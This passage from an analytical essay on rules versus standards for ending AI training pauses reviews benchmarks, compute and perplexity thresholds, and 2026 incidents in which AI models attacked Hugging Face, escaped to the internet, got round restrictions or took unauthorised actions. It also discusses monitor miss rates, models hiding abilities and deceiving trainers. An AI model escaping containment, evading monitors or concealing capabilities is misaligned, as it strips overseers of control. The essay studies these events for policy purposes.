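If AI cuts every cost by the same proportion, the break-even number of decisions doesn't change. If AI mainly helps with drafting, a rule becomes worth writing even for a single decision. But if it mainly helps panels examine safety cases, a standard becomes cheaper than a rule for up to a dozen decisions.

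Casey and Niblett's argument is much stronger for driving than for ending a pause. A system that predicts safe speeds can learn from a vast number of journeys, some of which ended in crashes. Nobody has a comparable record of restarts that did and didn't lead to catastrophe. AI can still help with parts of the problem with measurable results, such as finding attacks that an existing test misses.

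### Designing experiments with measurable results

Models are already good at some of this work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for all of them. The benchmark compares how much computing a model and a human expert need to reach the same score.

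Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. On problems like these, AI could plausibly make it cheaper to build an evaluation for a rule and to run the experiments that a safety case needs.

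The problems in *TasteVal* give the researcher a score to improve, but there is no such score for how convincing a safety case is. Models did much worse in an experiment on judging proposals for safety research than they did in *TasteVal*.

### Judging AI safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. The study recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also said how confident they were.

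To measure agreement, the experimenters compared each researcher's preferences with those of the researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussion, they agreed about 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence. At lower levels of confidence, agreement stayed near chance.

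Discussion therefore didn't make the researchers agree more with outsiders overall, but it seems to have made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. A panel deciding on restarts could approve a request only if its members are still strongly confident after discussing it. That would lead to many refusals, since the researchers were strongly confident after discussion in only 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals answering the same question.

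The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these problems. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and another 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A panel could still have disagreements of these last two kinds after spending four months on a safety case.

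For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The models agreed with the labels between 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and the rest were indistinguishable from it.

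More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but got most of the other 18 wrong. This is probably because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points.

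Both weaknesses would matter in a hearing. A developer could write a safety case that neatly answers every item in the regulator's request, and an AI judge might overrate it for that reason alone.

Past decisions might not help much either. Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences. This helped some models but not others, and the models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. Developers preparing for a hearing would be tempted to use the panel's earlier rulings in the same way.

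Models that are good at other tasks don't seem to necessarily have this kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both models were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with humans is less clear than the figures of 60% and 77% suggest. On the forum LessWrong, one of the developers of *TASTE* accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. The models had no discussion, and the researchers' agreement with each other was close to chance before they had one. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Both humans and models might do much better with weeks to work and the chance to run experiments.

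### What agreement says about accuracy

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so 77% measures agreement and not accuracy. Turning one into the other takes an assumption. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If agreement is 77%, *a* is about 87%. Under the same assumptions, a model that matches the researchers' labels 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

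But the equation has another solution, in which each researcher is right only 13% of the time, because two people who usually make the same wrong choice agree as often as two who usually make the right one. It seems unlikely that safety researchers are that bad at judging proposals, but agreement alone can't rule it out. The researchers have similar training and read the same papers, so some of their agreement may come from shared mistakes.

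Suppose, generously, that experts could tell safe training from unsafe training with the same 87% accuracy. In the earlier example, a panel that began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety needed evidence that multiplied those odds by 111, to 999 to 1. One expert's approval would multiply them by about 6.5, to only 58 to 1. Approval from three experts would be enough if their mistakes were independent. If the judges were AI models with 64% accuracy, the panel would need nine independent approvals, which nine copies of the same model could not provide.

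Even this comparison overstates the experts' accuracy, because the benchmark leaves out pairs that nobody felt sure about, and a request to restart might well be that uncertain. The researchers also only had to say which of two proposals was better, while a panel has to decide whether a single safety case is good enough. This change of format made little difference to Fable 5, whose implied preferences matched the labels 58% of the time when it scored proposals one at a time. But even a correct ranking of proposals doesn't establish how good a safety case must be to justify a restart.

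The stakes were also lower than they would be for a real panel. A researcher who misjudged a proposal in the experiment lost nothing, and no company stood to gain or lose billions of dollars. The judges' decisions in the legal experiments didn't affect real parties either. Real panels would have more reason to be careful but would also face more pressure.

A more relevant experiment would give several panels the same safety cases, some describing models in which the experimenters had hidden a dangerous flaw. Half the panels would follow a checklist and half would apply the phrase "adequate safeguards". The experiment would measure the cost of each approach and how often panels using it approved a dangerous model. Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one would take about 430 verdicts on flawed models under each approach. That might be feasible for AI judges or for panels that meet for an afternoon,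 but not for panels that spend four months on each case.

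## How numerical thresholds for AI have held up

Governments and companies have set numerical thresholds for frontier AI since 2023, long enough to see how well some of them hold up. Most either determine which developers have extra duties or signal that a model may have become dangerous. Their history gives some idea of what would happen to a limit like the 20% cyberattack score once models start to change, although their drafters did not write them for ending a pause.

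### Training compute

The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ in 2024, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, used 10²⁶ again.

Such thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before starting. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of text, so a model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). The thresholds probably also took little effort to set. They are all round numbers, and California reused the federal one, much as Eric Posner would expect of lawmakers.

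President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it appeared. The half-lives used earlier don't account for the chance that an election will end a rule's useful life. The EU's duties for developers above its threshold began to apply in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

Neither law stops anyone from training a model above its threshold, but doing so brings duties such as publishing a safety framework or evaluating the model for systemic risk. In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold too. Both legislatures evidently expected their figures to go out of date. The Commission can change the EU's number, and a California state agency must suggest updates to that state's definitions every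 year from 2027.

The main reason to expect this is that developers can improve a model without making it bigger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that frontier AI laws are largely based on the assumption that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Caputo cited growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and companies were turning to "reasoning", where a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The extra calculation happens when people use the model, so a limit on training compute does not cover it. Companies have also made large gains with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. California's compute total includes reinforcement learning, but that stage could add a lot of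 ability with relatively little compute.

Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 support Caputo's argument, at least up to late 2025. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Yet progress was speeding up. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so it hadn't reached a permanent limit.

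A fixed compute limit tends to become too lax because each year developers can build a more capable model just below it. It can also be too strict, since it may block a large model that is less capable than a smaller one with better post-training. If a treaty let training resume below 10²⁶ FLOP and never changed that limit, false restarts would become more likely over time.

### Scores on capability tests

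A test score more directly measures what a model can do, but a test stops being informative once every model does well on it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed informative for about three years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% when researchers published the exam in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting the result. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and a rule triggered by a score of 95% would never have taken effect.

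Scores on security tests have risen much faster. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

A drafter who set a danger level of 50% in August, nearly twice GPT-5's score, would have seen a model pass it within three months. That isn't necessarily a fault in the rule, because a limit is supposed to catch models that become dangerous. But the test was also running out of room. The odds of solving a challenge rose from about 0.37 to 3.2, or more than eightfold. Another rise of that size would put the score at about 96% by February 2026, where it could no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. (Codex-Max is a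 specialised coding model and GPT-5 is a general one, so part of the jump may come from comparing different kinds of model.)

If the test is useful for only those six months, a company that makes eight restart decisions a year would use a rule based on it four times, just above the break-even number of 3 in the earlier example. A regulator that makes two decisions a year would use the rule once.

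OpenAI responded to the jump by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Because these criteria are set out in words, someone has to judge whether a test result meets them. OpenAI later had to make the same kind of judgment about its Astra model at the higher "Critical" level.

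A restart condition based on a saturated test mostly causes false holds. If every new model scores above 90%, a rule that requires a score below 20% keeps all of them halted, including any that a developer could safely contain.

### How perplexity works

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because models don't reach its limit so quickly. Suppose a passage continues with three words, and the model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model has done as well as someone picking each word from four equally likely options. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

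Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one. OpenAI published a score of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). These scores must be logarithms, because perplexity can't be below 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

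A model's perplexity depends on how it splits text into tokens. If another company's model splits the same three words into six tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz notes that differences in training data also affect the score, which makes companies' scores hard to compare, and that OpenAI may not have corrected its graph for a change in how its own models split text. OpenAI also admits that it measured the scores on a small amount of text. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for differences in how models split text, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

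### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to pass common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

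OpenAI followed a week later with *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold, but it gives no number either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that it doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh if developers would stop at each threshold, but without a number they can't know when to stop.

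Under the proposal, developers would have to stop at a numerical threshold (a rule) and could continue once they had "sufficient safeguards" (a standard). OpenAI has written only the standard so far, as one would expect from the cost analysis, because a phrase is much easier to agree on than a number.

Part of the work of choosing the threshold would be finding out how perplexity relates to danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, as observing that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Publishing scores also shows competitors how far along a company is, a disadvantage OpenAI has already accepted.

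Anthropic's chief science officer replied in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

First, loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to an even wider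 gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. At almost no cost, a company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on capability gives companies a reason to want a bad score, when they usually want a good one. Having an outside examiner test models on secret text wouldn't help if the company had deliberately made its model worse at predicting text in ways that don't affect its usefulness.

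The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, a 2023 agreement among developers not to go meaningfully below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which is far more capable than GPT-4. The limit would have begun to stop new models regularly only in 2026, once pretraining improved again.

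Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how quickly this kind of limit loosens. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds elsewhere, progress that would otherwise take 12 months would take about 23 months under a fixed limit. Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could slow progress, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

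Slowing progress by half could still be valuable, and a limit on perplexity would probably work better than one on compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR commenter who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which shows up in perplexity but not in a count of operations. Kaplan doesn't reject perplexity as a measure, but would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

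### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for the last of these, but the company has found it hard to tell whether that threshold has been crossed. The argument has mostly been about whether AI makes Anthropic's research twice as fast.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on this risk and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. That evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

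Anthropic reported publicly in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR read an unpublished version of the report with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

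Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so the figure of 1.97, though below 2, couldn't by itself settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

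METR published its own measurement on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The work took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind the index.

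The answer also depends on which causes of the acceleration count. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, a pace of 1.9 times the old one implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is below 2. Using the top of the confidence interval instead, AI alone would have raised it to 2.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so a compute threshold would not have detected it.

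Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The policy permits this because the threshold, though written like a rule, covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects.

Acting on a forecast makes sense when a threshold serves as a warning, because a company that waits for proof might be well past the threshold by the time it has any. METR took most of three months to measure the speed-up. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it treated every new model as potentially "High". But relying on forecasts would be dangerous in a test for ending a pause, because a developer could restart just by expecting its safeguards to work.

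Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement either. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies speed up. One of the main attractions of a numerical rule is that anyone can verify the result, but that is much harder when the data are secret.

### Starting a halt and ending one

A number that works well as a threshold for stopping may be useless for restarting, although Alaga and Schuett treated the two thresholds as counterparts. For example, a law could halt a project when its training compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP. The project's total can never fall back below that number, however much the developer improves its security, so the same number can't show when it is safe to continue. A treaty could still use a compute cap to define which training it allows, as in Finke's proposal, but it would need another test for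 when to raise the cap.

| Measure | Use for starting a halt | Use for ending one |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good, since developers know it in advance | None, since the total never falls |
| Perplexity | Fair, but misses reinforcement learning | None, since better safeguards don't change it |
| Capability score | Good, since a success shows that the ability exists | Weak, since a lower score may mean that the model is hiding the ability |
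| Speed-up of AI research | Fair, if people agree on how to measure it | None, since the pause itself slows research |
| Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | Good, if the share drops | Fair, since it measures a safeguard directly |

Starting a halt also requires less accuracy than ending one. A regulator can tolerate quite a few false alarms if each leads to a few weeks of investigation. A test that 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe models pass would, as an alarm, catch nine out of ten dangerous models. But if the chance of danger is 10% before the test, a pass reduces it only to about 1.2%, twelve times the 0.1% threshold used earlier.

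Existing safety policies mostly use thresholds to trigger action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Test results can show that a model has reached such a capability, but judging whether the safeguards are sufficient requires evidence about the safeguards themselves.

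Drafters could put a number on some of that evidence. Examiners might, for instance, secretly have a model attempt forbidden actions and count how often the developer's monitors notice. To be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of attempts, the examiners would need about 300 attempts without a miss, which is feasible if the attempts are automated. Kaplan has similarly suggested tracking how well models evade monitoring. The result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour that the examiners thought to test, and a more capable model might find others.

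## How AI companies decided to resume training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026 and then had to decide when to resume. They stated their conditions for restarting in words rather than numbers, and chose most of them after they had stopped. These decisions are the most direct evidence so far on how people end an AI pause. But the pauses were all partial and lasted weeks, and the company that wanted to train also decided whether it could.

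### OpenAI in July and August

In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

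Over the following weeks, OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements. Workloads that run untrusted code need stronger isolation, and riskier workloads need network barriers arranged so that a single breach doesn't create a way out. An engineer can check most of this for each workload, so the requirements are fairly close to a rule. OpenAI wrote them after the halt began, when it knew a good deal about what had gone wrong.

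In early August OpenAI also had to decide what to do about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

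OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either of these things. It acted because the evidence was inconclusive, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to carry on as before. But it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. During that time it attacked its own research environments to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Many Astra and cyber-related workloads had yet to meet the new requirements, and OpenAI was moving its safety research to the new environments first.

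OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run also remained on hold, but under a different kind of condition. The company would do smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI therefore had something like a rule for the many similar workloads and a standard for the single large run, as the usual cost analysis recommends.

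If the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Alerts could come at any hour from any monitored training run, so it makes sense to settle the response in advance. OpenAI gave no matching rule for resuming the activity.

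### Testing a safeguard before a restart

OpenAI had already made a related decision about a model built for long tasks. It withdrew the model from internal use after the model got round its restrictions, and restored limited access weeks later. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI reported on July 20 that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and that it judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

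Such a replay measures a safeguard directly, so a rule could be based on it. OpenAI would need to set a pass mark beforehand and replay far more than a small set of cases, perhaps the 300 or so calculated earlier as the number needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

A replay's results also apply only to work that uses the same safeguards. One day after that account, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The company had left the deployment safeguards off during the test that led to the attack, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. Even a perfect score on the replay would not have shown that the test was safe. A condition for restarting therefore needs to specify which activities it covers, and someone has to check that the safeguards are running in each of them.

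### The exit condition in OpenAI's framework

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI halts development after a Critical finding in cybersecurity until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". One criticism is that this is circular, because OpenAI has not published the standard, so in practice it is whatever OpenAI considers good enough for a Critical model. Even if the company followed its procedure perfectly, outsiders would have no way to judge whether it restarted too soon.

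OpenAI's framework is clearer about who decides. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group evaluates the models and reports to OpenAI's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Naming the decision-makers makes someone responsible for a mistake but doesn't help anyone predict the decision.

The condition can also be read as an instruction to write a rule. OpenAI would stop, work out what controls a Critical model needs, write them down and then continue. This resembles Finke's proposal that a new body should specify the conditions for ending a treaty while the treaty's limits are in force, except that Finke's body would be separate from the developers.

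Taken literally, though, "specified" is a weak requirement. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra on the same day as the finding, so a halt under the framework could have ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI went further than the framework required and kept workloads paused until they met the controls. A better-worded condition would require the controls to be in place and tested.

OpenAI came closest to replying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, during a later halt. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and offers initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify these practices.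 Outsiders can learn from the guidelines what a safety case should cover, which is an improvement, but not how strong the case has to be.

Some of the vagueness is excusable. The right controls for Astra depended on weaknesses that OpenAI found only in July, so a detailed list written years earlier would probably have missed them. Full details could also help an attacker. Neither reason justifies OpenAI's failure to publish at least the main criteria in the weeks between stopping and restarting, when it knew about the weaknesses.

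Part of such a standard already exists for security. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection against the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind relate their requirements to these levels. But the levels concern theft rather than a model getting out, which was OpenAI's problem in July.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also about to change the framework, while workloads were still paused. The announced changes would add safeguards at more stages of training, so they seem to make the policy stricter. Even so, a company that can revise its test during a pause faces the problem Kydland and Prescott warned about, because it is most tempted to weaken the test while its computers sit idle. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes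 a process for approving updates, but OpenAI runs that process itself.

By early September, about a month after the Critical finding, OpenAI had announced Astra as its newest model (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). The company had evidently concluded that its safeguards were good enough.

### Anthropic's policy and its summer pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explained in the policy that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

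By that reasoning, the right time to resume depends on what rivals are doing as well as on a company's own safeguards. Carlsmith's argument about unapproved projects catching up implies the same. This may well be true, but it makes a published test much harder to write, because a company would have to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside. It would also let a company resume without fixing the problem that made it stop.

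In August, by contrast, OpenAI's Sam Altman thought that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", ABC News reported.

Anthropic did pause on its own that summer, despite the change in its policy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, at the start of September, that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a security test run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

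Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Judging by the dates, Anthropic's own pause was probably under way or just over at the time. The guardrails may have been new, so Anthropic's claim could be consistent with its pause. But outsiders could not have learned from the claim that Anthropic had also needed to stop.

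Anthropic built a system that checks a model's actions as it works. If an action looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan lists these changes but doesn't mention a test they had to pass before training resumed. Other developers could copy the safeguards, but they couldn't learn from this case how much evidence they would need to resume training.

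Both companies asked METR to review their incidents, and OpenAI also asked Redwood Research, another outside group. Redwood attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's models to a drive for high scores rather than a long-term scheme. Such a finding could affect a decision to restart, because a company might fix score-chasing by changing the rewards in training, while a model with a hidden plan could behave well until the checks were over. But the reviewers' announced task was to study what had happened, and the companies kept the decision to restart for themselves.

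### The halt after September 20

On September 20, another OpenAI model reached the public internet during a training run that was supposed to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI would resume once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

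The requirement to close a particular gap is close to a rule, because whether the gap is closed is mostly a question of fact. The red-teaming requirement is a standard, because it doesn't specify how much red-teaming OpenAI would do, who would do it or what result would count as a pass. OpenAI published the condition within a week of the incident and before it restarted, so outsiders could compare it with the eventual decision.

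The incident also shows how a safety case can fail. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient. On that evidence, at least some of the summer's restarts were false restarts, although the harm seems to have been small.

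A rule would not necessarily have prevented this. If a checklist had required network restrictions, the training run would have passed, because it had them. But the restrictions had a gap, and someone would have had to try hard to get through them to find it. A rule requiring such an attempt might have caught the problem, and so might a panel that insisted on one. The thoroughness of the testing probably mattered more in this case than whether the decision to restart was governed by a rule or a standard.

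OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, about four weeks after news of the wider halt. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access for frontier training. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported the resumption.

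In August OpenAI required extra isolation for workloads it considered riskier, so it had to decide which workloads those were. By October it had banned internet access for all frontier training. Kaplow expected precedent to turn a standard into a rule in much this way, and here it took about two months. Like most simple rules, the ban is probably over-inclusive, since some research that needs the live web would be safe. Researchers will presumably ask for exceptions, as Diver's pilots did.

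The ban covers only one way training can go wrong. A model that stays offline could still learn to deceive its trainers, and there is not yet a similarly simple rule for deciding whether a model is aligned.

### A delay that no incident prompted

Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who suggested that the summer's pauses might be a success for the campaign to slow AI development. Roon added that next time companies should act "proactively", before they lose control of anything. On November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a delay of that kind, saying the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

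*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph of Amodei's essay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the extra weeks mainly to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment. Amodei stressed that the company wasn't reacting to an incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

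This decision combines a date with a standard. The date is a minimum, so Anthropic could wait longer if it isn't ready in January. The standard, which concerns alignment and security, is supposed to determine whether it is ready, but includes no measure that an outsider could apply. If pretraining starts in January, the public won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or just reached its planned date.

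Korobkin's work suggests that a panel meeting after a cyberattack will concentrate on hacking and neglect other dangers, which is a reason to write the test before an incident. Anthropic had no recent accident to respond to, and it considered alignment and theft together. But it also had no specific failure to fix, which makes it harder to know when the work is finished.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a much broader condition for stopping, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The condition depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and Amodei doesn't describe what evidence would change their minds.

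### Two models withdrawn by the US government

In the summer, the US government made a comparable decision about releasing models rather than training them. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that the government is in effect licensing models, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

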